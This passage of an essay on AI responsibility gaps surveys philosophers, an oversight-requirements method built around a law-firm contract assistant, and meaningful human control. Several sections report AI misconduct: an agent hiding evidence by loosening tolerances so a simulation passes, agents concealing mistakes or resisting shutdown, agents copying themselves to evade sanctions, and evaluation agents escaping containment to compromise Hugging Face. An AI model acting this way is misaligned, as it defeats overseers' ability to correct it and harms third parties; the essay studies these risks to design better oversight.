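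Himmelreich claims only that lack of control does not produce a responsibility gap. Whether the commander is blameworthy depends on the evidence available, the commander's duties and the care taken, so Himmelreich's reply returns to the question of whether the risk was reasonable.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that it is a mistake to describe a machine as acting on its own. A person chooses an automated car's destination, other people make the rules it drives under, and someone who can intervene or update the software supervises it. Nyholm regards this as a collaboration in which the humans are in charge. He compares it to a bank robbery in which a child holds the gun and does most of the work, but an adult started the robbery and supervises it, so the adult should be held responsible. He thinks a robot that appeared from nowhere and joined a battle might leave a responsibility gap,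 but actual military robots have commanders and engineers.

Nyholm suggests finding the responsible people by asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands in broad terms how it works. The answers can be different people. In the contract case, the partners can stop using the assistant, the paralegal sees its output, and the vendor knows the most about how it works. Nyholm admits that dividing responsibility among several people is difficult and does not try to settle how it should be done.

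The comparison with a bank robbery is also too easy, because the robbery was wrong from the start and was the adult's idea. A firm that uses AI to review contracts has a good aim, and the missed clause defeats it. The firm is more like an adult who sends a child to the shop, where the child knocks over a display of glasses. Whether the adult is to blame depends on the child's age and on what the adult could have expected. The vendor can update the software, but it usually does so after something has gone wrong, which protects the next client. People are also responsible for how they use tools, so it matters less whether software can collaborate with anyone.

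Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They argue that either the harm is blameless or the appropriate blame is indirect and falls on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They think people should worry instead about machines that pose more risk than is morally acceptable, a problem they call a control gap. If the acceptable standard for the law firm were one missed clause in 1,000 contracts, an assistant that led the firm to miss one in 200 would have a control gap from its first day. The firm could discover this by testing, before any client lost money.

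In 2024, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks revised the definition of a control gap to mean a discrepancy between the causal control that an agent exercises and the moral control that it should possess or emulate. They hold that people have a second-order "duty of moral control", and they call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. That view is understandable, since it is odd to say that blame is fitting when there is nobody whom it would be fitting to blame. Da Silva's definition avoids this problem by treating the gap as a conflict between intuitions and theories.

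Control gaps are probably the more useful concept for an organisation deciding whether to use an AI system. But even a machine that meets the standard will harm some people, and the standard itself may be too lax. The people who deserve indirect blame may also deserve too little of it, leaving a gap of degree. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, by contrast, thinks that AI makes responsibility abundant.

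### Could the machine be responsible?

The philosopher Christian List rejects the fourth premise, at least in principle. People already hold companies and other organised groups responsible, and List argues that AI systems could qualify on similar grounds. On his account, an agent, human or not, can bear responsibility if it can make moral judgements about its options, has access to the information it needs and controls what it chooses. His claim is about what an AI system could be, so it does not show that the law firm's assistant meets these conditions now.

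*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that robots could never be morally responsible, because products of engineering cannot have the autonomy that moral responsibility requires. This is not obvious, since people do not choose their genes or upbringing either. Sparrow's objection about punishment is a better argument against machine responsibility. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls it the "no appropriate subject of punishment objection". If a sanction cannot matter to the machine, it is hard to see what blaming the machine would achieve.

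*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* agrees that a responsible agent must be capable of being affected by other people's reactions, and that present machines are not. It leaves open whether future machines could be, using a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's neurons one by one with microchips that do the same job. It is hard to say at what point the person would stop feeling pain. But feeling pain is not enough for moral responsibility, since a dog can feel pain and nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. A language model's apology is also weak evidence of remorse, because the model learned from text full of apologies and would produce one whether or not it felt any.

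Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto propose setting these questions aside. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately as needed, so an AI agent might be subject to legal sanctions without having a vote. Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies, leaving no owner to sue if it causes harm.

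Maritime law dealt with a similar difficulty by allowing courts to proceed against the ship. When the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim, whether or not the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the law could require AI agents to have registered capital or insurance. Their precedent is the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that an owner gave a slave to do business with, which also limited the owner's liability.

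On this approach, it matters less whether sanctions mean anything to the machine. Seizing an agent's money compensates the victim however the agent feels, and shutting the agent down prevents further harm. Leibo and colleagues also hope for some deterrence, because an agent with property has something to lose. They recognise that an agent facing a sanction could copy itself and acquire new credentials, much as some company owners wind up a business to escape its debts and start again under another name. Any system of sanctions would therefore have to make new identities expensive.

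The proposal could get victims paid, but like selling a ship, it does not establish who is to blame. It also helps little where an organisation supervises the system. The law firm can be found and is presumably insured. If its contract assistant were a legal person with a small fund of its own, the firm could blame the assistant, and the client might recover less. The case for limited personhood is much stronger for agents that have no identifiable owner.

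### Would a gap be bad?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace his position to an older dispute about what makes people responsible. Many philosophers think that certain capacities, such as control, make a person responsible, and that blame is correct when it tracks those capacities. Peter Strawson reversed this in 1962, arguing that being responsible depends on human practices such as resentment and gratitude. Tigard follows Strawson and stresses that these practices can adapt to new technology because they are flexible and include demanding explanations as well as assigning blame.

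A standard objection to Strawson's view is that it would seem to make toddlers responsible if a society began to blame them. His followers reply that the blame must also be fitting. But it is hard to say whether blaming the paralegal is fitting without considering what the paralegal knew and could have done. Tigard is right that someone may be answerable when no one deserves blame, but that does not guarantee that there will always be someone it is proper to blame. Oimann and Tollon found no author who shares Strawson's view and also believes in responsibility gaps, which suggests that much of the disagreement is not about AI.

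Peter Königs doubts that gaps would be a serious problem even if they existed. He argues that people who worry about them have not made clear when they arise or why they matter, and he tries to allay worries about their consequences and about justice in war. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a similar argument about two purposes of holding people responsible, preventing further wrongs and affirming the victim's dignity. If a hiring algorithm ignores women's applications, a programmer may be able to correct it without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier without identifying a culprit.

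The point about prevention holds only if someone has a reason to pay the programmer, and preferably to look for the fault before it does damage. Fear of blame is one reason, but a duty to pay compensation can be another. Deterrence therefore weakens most where the law also has a gap. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that this would happen with fully autonomous weapons. Programmers would seldom intend or foresee the robot's crimes, and commanders are criminally liable only if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it.

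A funeral also does not give relatives an explanation of the death. Sparrow holds that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims of harm by AI can make sense of it, and gives attitudes such as resentment an important part in this. If the firm tells its client that one contract in 200 goes wrong and theirs was one of them, the client has an accurate explanation but may have nobody to resent. Some clients would find this easier to live with than a lawyer's betrayal, while others would feel that the firm had treated them as insignificant.

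Danaher, who warned of a retribution gap in 2016, argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are welcome when they involve tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone and the person who chooses has to live with it. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it faces such a choice. Letting a machine choose would spare the doctor that burden, but only if people accepted that no one was responsible for the result.

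There is something humane in relieving the doctor of this choice, but the family of the patient who did not get the bed may want a person to explain why. Someone also has to choose the rule that the machine applies, so part of the burden moves to the hospital's managers. The argument covers only truly tragic choices, not tasks such as reviewing a contract, and organisations would have a motive to describe their ordinary decisions as harder than they are.

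Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject both the view that responsibility gaps are intractable and the view that they are a false problem. Oimann and Tollon, who take no position on whether gaps exist, say that assigning responsibility fairly is essential for public trust in democracies. Trust can suffer even if there is no gap, because people may behave as if there were one. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical risk of military AI is that commanders will use it as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgement. A law firm's partners could do the same with an AI assistant. If they believe no one can be responsible for what it misses, they have less reason to test it, and they would deserve blame for not testing it.

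## How mismatches between autonomy, transparency and authority create gaps

An organisation can easily create something like a responsibility gap by making people answer for a system that they cannot understand, change or stop, even if philosophers may doubt that AI itself creates such gaps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight gives an illusion of human control when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. Mao and colleagues, who devised the law firm scenario, offer a method for finding such mismatches before anyone builds the software. Their field is requirements engineering, the practice of working out what a system has to do and stating it in a form that developers can build from and test against. They start from the premise that at least one person must keep both decisive control of the outcome and an informed understanding of it, which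 roughly combines the control and knowledge conditions.

### Four kinds of system and five kinds of overseer

The analyst first classifies the system by how often people can intervene in what it generates and by how much of its reasoning and uncertainty they can see. Mao and colleagues call these control frequency and transparency. Each can be high or low, so there are four patterns.

| | High transparency | Low transparency |
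|---|---|---|
| **Frequent control** | Co-generation, such as a writing assistant that a person works with continuously | Blind steering, such as a recommendation tool that keeps updating for reasons its user cannot see |
| **Infrequent control** | Review and approve, such as a report generator whose interpretable output people check afterwards | Autonomous generation, such as a summariser that runs without feedback along the way |

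The analyst then classifies people by their authority (operational, supervisory or audit) and their type of involvement (active control, approval, monitoring or correction). Several of the twelve combinations make little sense. An auditor who also controlled the system, for example, would be auditing their own work. Mao and colleagues keep five common roles. Operators control generation directly, and maintainers correct it afterwards. Reviewers approve outputs, coordinators oversee the whole process, and auditors check past work for compliance. The analyst can add other factors, such as the sensitivity of the data or an overseer's workload.

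### Twenty possible gaps

Pairing four patterns with five roles gives twenty combinations, and Mao and colleagues name a potential responsibility gap for every one.

| | Co-generation | Blind steering | Review and approve | Autonomous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Procedural: unclear when to step in | Epistemic: intervenes without understanding | Normative: accountable without power to influence | Disempowerment: accountable for unseen processes |
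| **Reviewer** | Redundancy: checks overlap | Informational: approves with too little explanation | Credibility: relies on partial or unreliable evidence | Accountability: approves what they may not modify |
| **Coordinator** | Coordination: boundaries of authority unclear | Delegation: sees too little to allocate responsibility | Escalation: unclear who must respond | Ownership: many share, none accepts |
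| **Maintainer** | Temporal: updates lag behind use | Visibility: fixes faults without knowing the cause | Feedback: reports arrive late | Reactive: acts only after harm |
| **Auditor** | Trace: constant revision obscures origins | Traceability: logs are incomplete | Control: finds breaches but cannot intervene | Moral: justification comes only afterwards |

In an epistemic gap, a person has control over the output but lacks the knowledge to use it well. Someone who keeps rewording a prompt until a summary looks right may remove one error and introduce another without noticing. More opportunities to intervene would not help, because the person does not know which changes are improvements.

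In a normative gap, an operator is accountable for outcomes but has no authority to influence how the system behaves. For instance, a clerk who runs a vendor's report generator might have to answer for the reports without access to the instructions that the vendor gave the model. "Operator" is an awkward term for this clerk, because Mao and colleagues define an operator as someone who controls generation through continuous interaction, which this type of system hardly allows. The clerk's job description seems to imply a kind of control that the software does not provide.

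An accountability gap arises when a reviewer formally approves results that they have no authority to modify. The name is confusing because the reviewer is accountable but lacks the power that would make this fair. It also matters whether the reviewer may refuse approval. A benefits officer who cannot edit an automated decision letter but can stop it from going out still has considerable control over the harm. If the officer can only approve the letter, they have no control, and their signature shows only that someone was present.

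An ownership gap arises when several people share responsibility for an outcome but nobody clearly accepts it. It differs in kind from the other three gaps because each person may have enough knowledge and power to act. It is also a less convincing example of missing responsibility, since people can be responsible for an outcome without accepting that they are.

### From the contract case to requirements

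Mao and colleagues class the contract assistant as autonomous generation because it works through each contract without being steered and its reasoning is hard to interpret. They add one extra factor, high sensitivity, because a mistake could have legal or financial consequences. The paralegal is a reviewer and the senior lawyer is a coordinator, so their table shows an accountability gap and an ownership gap.

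To turn these into requirements, they use an established method that starts with a main goal, divides it into smaller goals, assigns each to a person or a system, looks for obstacles, and writes requirements that remove them. The main goal is for people to review and approve the assistant's revisions using transparent and traceable evidence. The paralegal therefore has to confirm that every revision is accurate, relevant and legally sound, and the assistant has to supply the material for doing so. One obstacle is that the paralegal may not be able to see enough of the reasoning to validate a revision. The other is that the assistant may keep no record of its evidence. Four requirements follow:

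1. For each revision, the assistant shows its sources, an indication of confidence and a short summary of its reasoning.
2. The paralegal verifies that the evidence supports each change before approving it.
3. The assistant logs its reasoning and sources for every clause it analyses.
4. The senior lawyer audits the logs periodically.

These requirements are reasonable, but they do not fit the diagnosis very well. The paralegal in the scenario may approve or modify the assistant's revisions, so there is no accountability gap as the table defines it. The paralegal lacks evidence, which is closer to what the table calls the informational gap, but the table places that gap under blind steering, where people can intervene frequently. The confusion comes partly from the word "control". The paralegal has little control over how the assistant generates a revision but a good deal over what happens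 to it next. Mao and colleagues list approval after generation as a point at which people can intervene, so another analyst could reasonably give the assistant a high score for control. They acknowledge that participants in their study mostly treated control as something people either have or lack, although there are several kinds and degrees of it.

The requirements would also do little about the missed clause. The first two apply only to revisions the assistant proposes, so if it proposes none, there is no evidence to display or verify. The log is more promising because it covers every clause. It might show that the assistant had read the bad clause and found no risk, but the senior lawyer would probably not discover this until an audit, after the client had signed. Requiring someone to read the highest-risk clauses without the assistant would be more likely to prevent the loss.

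The first requirement gives the paralegal the means to fulfil the duty that the second imposes. A firm could quickly add the duty to a job description but put off paying for the display, which would make the mismatch worse. Even with the display, checking a contract's forty proposed revisions against their sources would take two hours at three minutes each, so a paralegal with half an hour could check only ten. The method includes workload as an optional factor, but the worked example omits it.

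None of the four requirements closes the ownership gap either, because none establishes who will answer to the client for the finished contract. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2026) addresses this more directly by treating responsibility as a design problem to solve before deployment. It calls for a clearly assigned owner for each of six functions, including validating the model, checking its outputs, detecting harm and keeping the audit trail. An assigned owner may still neglect the job, but can no longer claim to have thought it was someone else's.

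### The user study

Mao and colleagues tested their method on 24 people. Seventeen were computer science students, and the rest were software engineers, quantitative analysts and early-career researchers. Each participant wrote oversight requirements for two imaginary hospital systems. They used the established goal-based method for one system and, for the other, the extended version, which adds the patterns, roles and gaps.

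One system helps a physician draw up treatment plans. It shows its reasoning, confidence and relevant guidelines, and the physician can change the inputs, ask for alternatives and approve the final plan. The other system writes follow-up messages to discharged patients, including instructions about medication, and sends them without anyone checking each one. A coordinator receives periodic reports on completion rates and patient feedback, and staff occasionally review selected messages.

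Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the new method was better than the old one in various respects. Separately, two experts scored the requirements from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced which document, and discussed their differences until they agreed.

| Quality | Participants' agreement that the new method was better | Experts' score, old method | Experts' score, new method |
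|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.33 | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Consistency | 4.04 | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Process traceability | 4.08 | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Feasibility | 3.63 | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| Representational traceability | 4.46 | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Conformance | 4.17 | 4.21 | 4.58 |
| Overall | 4.33 | 3.71 | 3.88 |

Process traceability concerns whether a reader can follow the reasoning from start to finish, while representational traceability concerns whether the document preserves the links between patterns, roles, gaps and requirements. The new method did well on representational traceability, as expected, since it has people fill in a table of those links. It also took only slightly longer, averaging 30.6 minutes compared with 29.1.

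Completeness matters most for finding responsibility gaps, because a method that reveals hidden problems should lead people to cover more of them. Participants thought the method did this, but the experts saw almost no difference. With 24 documents for each method, the gain of 0.04 in the experts' scores amounts to one extra point on one document. Based on those scores, the method seems to have made the requirements tidier but not noticeably more thorough.

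The participants' ratings deserve less weight than the experts'. Every statement they rated described the new method as better, and they all used the old method first, so some of the apparent improvement could come from practice. Mao and colleagues call the results initial evidence and say that nobody has yet validated the method in real industrial projects. The two hospital systems were not built, so the study could not show whether the requirements would help a person catch an error or make it fairer to blame that person.

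### A gap in every cell

An analyst also cannot use the table to decide which of the two hospital systems is safer, because every cell contains a gap and the table does not measure severity. The physician can see why the assistant recommends a treatment, can change the recommendation and makes the final decision. There is little doubt about who should answer for the plan, but the table still gives the physician a potential gap, either procedural or one of redundancy. The follow-up system, which would worry most people far more, gets an ownership gap. If it sends a patient the wrong dose, the coordinator's report may count the message as successfully delivered.

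Mao and colleagues describe the gaps as potential, and a checklist can be useful even if some of its items turn out not to apply. If the table is used as a checklist, it should prompt the analyst to look for evidence that a gap exists. It would also need a step for recording that a pairing causes no problem in the case at hand, or only a minor one.

A more philosophical objection is that many of the entries are not responsibility gaps in Da Silva's sense, in which a case calls for more responsibility than anyone can bear. By a rough count, eight of the twenty are failures of coordination, such as overlapping checks, late updates and managers who are unsure which of them should respond. If a maintainer acts only after harm because nobody assigned the work of prevention, whoever should have assigned it may well be to blame. The two gaps about tracing outputs concern missing records, which make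 it harder to find the people responsible but don't reduce their responsibility.

*Diffused responsibility* (2022), on AI that supports clinical decisions, describes responsibility gaps both as a result of managing shared responsibility badly and as a risk of using AI that organisations can avoid. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly attributes gaps to how delegation is structured rather than to complexity. If these two papers are right, the search for a responsible person should start with those who designed the arrangement. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) notes that people with more influence over a situation, especially those able to shape it, may bear more responsibility for it.

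That applies even to the gaps in which an overseer lacks knowledge or power. A partner who makes a paralegal approve forty revisions in half an hour has the authority that the paralegal lacks, and can foresee what will happen. The paralegal's excuse is therefore evidence against the partner. A gap remains only if the partner has a good excuse too, for example because the vendor misstated how much checking the AI assistant needed, and even then the vendor is to blame. As with Matthias's argument, it takes a whole series of legitimate excuses to leave nobody responsible. However, a mismatch does reliably expose the wrong person to blame. Mao and colleagues note that organisations can shift liability for AI errors onto designated reviewers even when the documentation is transparent.

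### Should authority match responsibility?

Writers on management argued about this sort of mismatch long before there were AI systems to oversee. The parity principle, a staple of management textbooks, holds that every position should have equal authority and responsibility. Lyndall Urwick, who defended the principle, thought an organisation needed it at every level to work smoothly. On this view, the clerk who answers for reports without being able to influence them has a badly designed job, and the firm should give the clerk either more authority or less responsibility.

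Chester Barnard, a telephone executive and organisation theorist, thought the principle was plainly false. 飯野 (1975) recounts the dispute in *バーナード対アーウィック* ("Barnard versus Urwick", by Haruki Iino). Barnard's favourite example was the salesman, who is responsible for sales but has no authority to make anybody buy. He argued that a good manager knows how to get people to do things they cannot be ordered to do, and that in any healthy organisation responsibility exceeds the authority to command. But he accepted that nobody can justly be responsible for a third party's specific act without authority over that party.

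Urwick replied that customers are not part of the organisation, so the company has no authority over them to delegate. For the same reason, the salesman is not responsible for what any particular customer does. If he sells well overall, nobody should blame him for one eccentric customer.

The two are closer than they sound, since both would judge the salesman on his overall results and not blame him for one refusal. Overseers can sensibly be judged the same way, because a paralegal cannot guarantee catching any given clause but can generally influence how many are caught. But a salesman may visit hundreds of customers, whereas the paralegal sees few bad clauses. In the earlier example, the assistant misses a bad clause in five contracts a year. A careful paralegal who catches 60% of such clauses has about a 32% chance of missing at least three of the five. A bad year is therefore weak evidence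 of carelessness, and the firm would do better to ask whether the paralegal read the contracts.

Iino sides with Barnard and says that people often complain of having responsibility without authority when they simply don't want to do the work. This is partly true, since a paralegal with no power over the vendor can still report that the assistant ignores attached schedules, and would be at fault for noticing this and keeping quiet. Managers also sometimes deliberately hold people accountable for more than they control, to encourage them to cooperate with other departments and find new solutions. But this works only where people have some other means of influence. The salesman can persuade a customer, but an overseer whose reports go unread has no equivalent. Iino says that anyone who wants to preserve parity between authority and responsibility would have to widen "authority" to include persuasion,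 inducement and leadership. For an overseer it should also include time and information, since *Keeping an Eye on AI* holds that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have the control to carry it out.

Parity is also a poor rule for individual overseers. Mao and colleagues list a "control gap" for auditors who find breaches but lack the mandate or tools to intervene. In describing the roles, they explain that auditors lack these because active control would compromise their independence. An auditor only needs to be able to take the finding to someone who must act on it. For each type of error, the organisation needs someone who can see it, someone who can stop it, and a way for the first to alert the second in time.

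### The proxy gap

People who use AI often give up control deliberately. Mao and colleagues say that generative software produces "proxy gaps". They take the term from *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (Constantinescu, 2025), which applies it only to GenAI avatars. A GenAI avatar is a digital or robotic replica of a real person that speaks or acts for them, partly under their control and partly by itself. In that paper, a proxy gap arises when no one is morally responsible for what the avatar does because a language model comes between the person and their replica.

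One reason is that nobody can be sure an avatar will decide as the person would in a new situation, as the philosopher Paula Sweeney had already pointed out. Constantinescu adds a "proxy-control paradox", in which people gain control over an outcome by giving up control over the process. A speaker who uses an avatar to address an audience in Russian can make herself understood, but she no longer chooses the words.

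Translation through an AI avatar can go wrong without any malfunction. At the 1987 White House summit, Ronald Reagan told Mikhail Gorbachev that they were meeting as adversaries. The Russian word for "adversaries" had unpleasant connotations, so the American interpreter used the word for "competitors", which Gorbachev received well. Constantinescu uses the story to show that a technically perfect translation can miss what matters in the context. A president speaking through an avatar might cause offence without knowing why.

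People may be too ready to accept blame for such things. In an experiment that Constantinescu describes, participants felt as if a humanoid robot's body were their own. When it insulted someone in their voice, without any input from them, they felt guilty and wanted to apologise. Constantinescu expects other people to blame an avatar's user just as readily, without the kind of investigation that follows the crash of a plane on autopilot.

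For the user to be responsible, Constantinescu sets four conditions:

1. The user understands that the AI will help to shape what the avatar does, and agrees to it.
2. The training data reflect the user's own data and values.
3. The user can veto the avatar's actions.
4. The avatar really does give the user more control over the outcome.

The veto is important but tends to be weakest where delegation is most useful. Constantinescu imagines an avatar that dodges a bullet before its user can react, which also leaves the user no time to object. The second condition is harder to accept, because someone who sends a generic chatbot to negotiate in their name, knowing that it has learned nothing about their values, seems more to blame for the result. Constantinescu's argument is stronger when an employer chooses the avatar and the employee has to use it. The employee is then not responsible, and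 either the organisation is to blame or there is a genuine responsibility gap.

The contract assistant does not impersonate the paralegal, so applying the term to generative software in general is a stretch. The distinction between process and outcome is still useful. The firm stopped having lawyers read every clause so that it could review contracts faster. It has more control over the outcome than before only if fewer bad clauses now reach its clients, which it can check by comparing old files with new ones. If more bad clauses get through, the firm works faster but serves its clients less well, and it cannot reasonably defend the assistant as an improvement in control.

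### Systems with authority

So far the mismatch has mostly been that people have more responsibility than authority. An AI agent that can act by itself has more authority than responsibility. Henri Fayol, an early management theorist, held that authority must come with responsibility (OpenStax, *Administrative and bureaucratic management*), and giving an agent the power to change files or run jobs breaks that rule. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) calls this an "accountability asymmetry", in which the agent chooses the action but the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it.

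DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the job finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. Either change would hide evidence the scientists need. A human scientist might be tempted to do the same, but knows it could damage their career. Engineers can retrain or shut down the agent afterwards, but it has no career to lose and so lacks that reason to hesitate.

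DeBardeleben thinks that giving agents something to lose could backfire, because an agent that valued its own continuation might conceal its mistakes or resist shutdown. He considers company liability necessary, but thinks it comes too late unless the company turns it into controls that operate before the agent acts. He proposes that the process that suggests an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it, and that an agent's authority should depend on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. An agent with the credentials to alter and submit a simulation, for example, needs much more supervision than one that only reads and summarises logs.

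How much a second check helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the law firm adds a second AI model to look for clauses that the first one missed. If each misses a bad clause in one contract out of 200, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it in one out of 40,000. If the vendor built both on the same underlying model and they fail on the same clauses, the second check adds nothing. Even an independent model would not bear any consequences, so the firm would still need a person with the authority to act on its warnings.

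The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how much authority an agent can acquire without anyone intending it. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation escaped from their test environment while looking for solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No human directed each step, but DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced exploits, reduced its tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed. This allocation of responsibility seems fair because, although nobody could have reviewed 17,600 actions one at a time, people at OpenAI had decided what the agents were allowed to attempt and how they would be contained.

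## What an overseer needs in order to be responsible

The authority to stop a system is of little use to an overseer who cannot tell when to stop it. Opponents of autonomous weapons met this problem early and called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Many governments and scholars liked the phrase, but no one had defined it in detail. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered a definition that engineers could design systems to meet, in civilian life as well as in war.

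A person can be in the loop without being in control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on helps to cause what follows, and so does someone who decides carefully but is mistaken about what the machine can do. It would be unfair to hold either fully responsible, at least if the job gave them no better option.

### Tracking and tracing

The definition adapts the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility. On their view, people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who knows he should go out to help someone in the street, but cannot make himself do it, fails the first requirement. A brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, so they apply both requirements to people and machines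 together.

The first condition becomes *tracking*. A system tracks human reasons if its behaviour would change when the relevant reasons changed. It must also respond to the facts that bear on those reasons, and good results do not prove that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It did well on similar pictures, but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

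A law firm could test its contract assistant in the same way. Suppose the assistant always flags unlimited liability under the heading "Indemnity". The firm could move the same wording to a section headed "General" and run the contract several more times. If the flag usually disappears, the assistant has been tracking the heading. The firm could also tell the assistant that this client cares more about speed than about liability, and see whether its proposals change. A poor result would not prove that the system as a whole fails to respond to the relevant reasons, because the people in it can respond to them instead, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out. For example, a paralegal who reads every clause can make up for an assistant that relies on headings.

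A system can track human reasons without being good. A commander, for example, might knowingly choose a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war and use it for an unlawful attack. The weapon does what the commander wants, so it is under meaningful human control, and the commander is clearly culpable.

The second requirement is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, in which responsibility for a crash traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, pilots should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them do their job. They have to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this check, so responsibility for an accident may trace back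 to an engineer or inspector. Designers must not make the check unreasonably difficult.

The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. The programmers of a weapon may know its limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this is arguably a responsibility gap. The same problem could arise in the contract case if the vendor's engineers knew that the assistant skipped attached schedules but thought checking was the lawyers' job, while the partner in charge took full responsibility but believed the assistant read every page.

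When tracing fails, somebody is often to blame. A vendor that does not disclose a known weakness is at fault, and the partner should have asked. The tracing condition is therefore more useful as a check before deployment than as a test of who is to blame afterwards.

The definition also leaves open how much understanding is enough. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether a person must know the system's inner logic or only how it typically behaves. It should be enough for the partner to know what kinds of clause the assistant misses and how often, since hardly anyone could meet a stricter standard for a language model.

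### Proximal and distal reasons

People usually have several reasons for an action, and a system can respond to some but not others. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges reasons by their distance from the behaviour they explain. A driver's intention to brake now is proximal, the plan to get home safely is more distal, and social norms and values are more distal still.

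They apply this to a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla Model S was driving in its "autopilot" mode, which required the driver to stay alert and ready to take over. Its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the driver, who had ignored several warnings to take the wheel, died. The car did respond to proximal reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. But it did not respond adequately to his intention to arrive alive. It did not detect the lorry, and it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he ignored the warnings.

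Distal reasons can also belong to people far from the machine. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car with an operator on board killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the legal process treated the operator as the person in control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this is too simple. Uber wanted to test unfinished features on public roads, and the state's authorities wanted to attract technology companies. Both aims helped determine what the car was doing there, so Uber and the authorities both owed the victim's relatives an explanation.

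Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a rule under which a system acts on a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy takes manual control of her car and then fails to slow down for an obstruction, so the car takes control back. The rule is sensible in an emergency, but elsewhere a conflict may mean that someone has changed their mind. If a client who had insisted on limited liability now tells the firm to accept an unlimited clause, the client may have made a mistake or decided that the deal is worth the risk, so an AI assistant should ask rather than follow the older instruction.

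It is also unclear whether a system should act only on good reasons. Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system should track the reasons that really count in favour of an action. Kozlovski replies with the example of a gambling addict who tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse to take him.

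Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often do not single out one best option. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, without thinking them exactly equal. Contracts involve smaller choices of this kind, such as between a revision that protects the client more fully and one that is less likely to annoy the other side. If the assistant always proposes the milder revision, each proposal is defensible, but the firm ends up with a negotiating policy that nobody chose.

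### Four conditions for effective oversight

Meaningful human control is a property of a whole system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what the individual overseer needs in order to reduce risk, and give four conditions:

1. *Causal power*: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
2. *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
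3. *Self-control*: the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
4. *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to do the job properly.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make an overseer morally responsible, and that effectiveness also requires the fourth, fitting intentions. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software and deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour is therefore fully responsible but ineffective. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job.

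Taken literally, the formula excuses an overseer who lacks self-control during a shift because they arrived drunk. Tracing corrects this. It also applies to employers, since a manager who schedules a double shift can foresee that the overseer will be too tired to concentrate.

### Two difficult jobs

In Darapaneni and colleagues' example, a reviewer checks about three hundred proposals a day for a lender. The reviewer has plenty of causal power, since rejecting a proposal to freeze a borrower's account protects that borrower. But an eight-hour day without breaks allows only about 96 seconds for each proposal. If a proper check takes six minutes, the reviewer can properly check 80 proposals and has to approve, reject or leave the other 220 without adequate knowledge.

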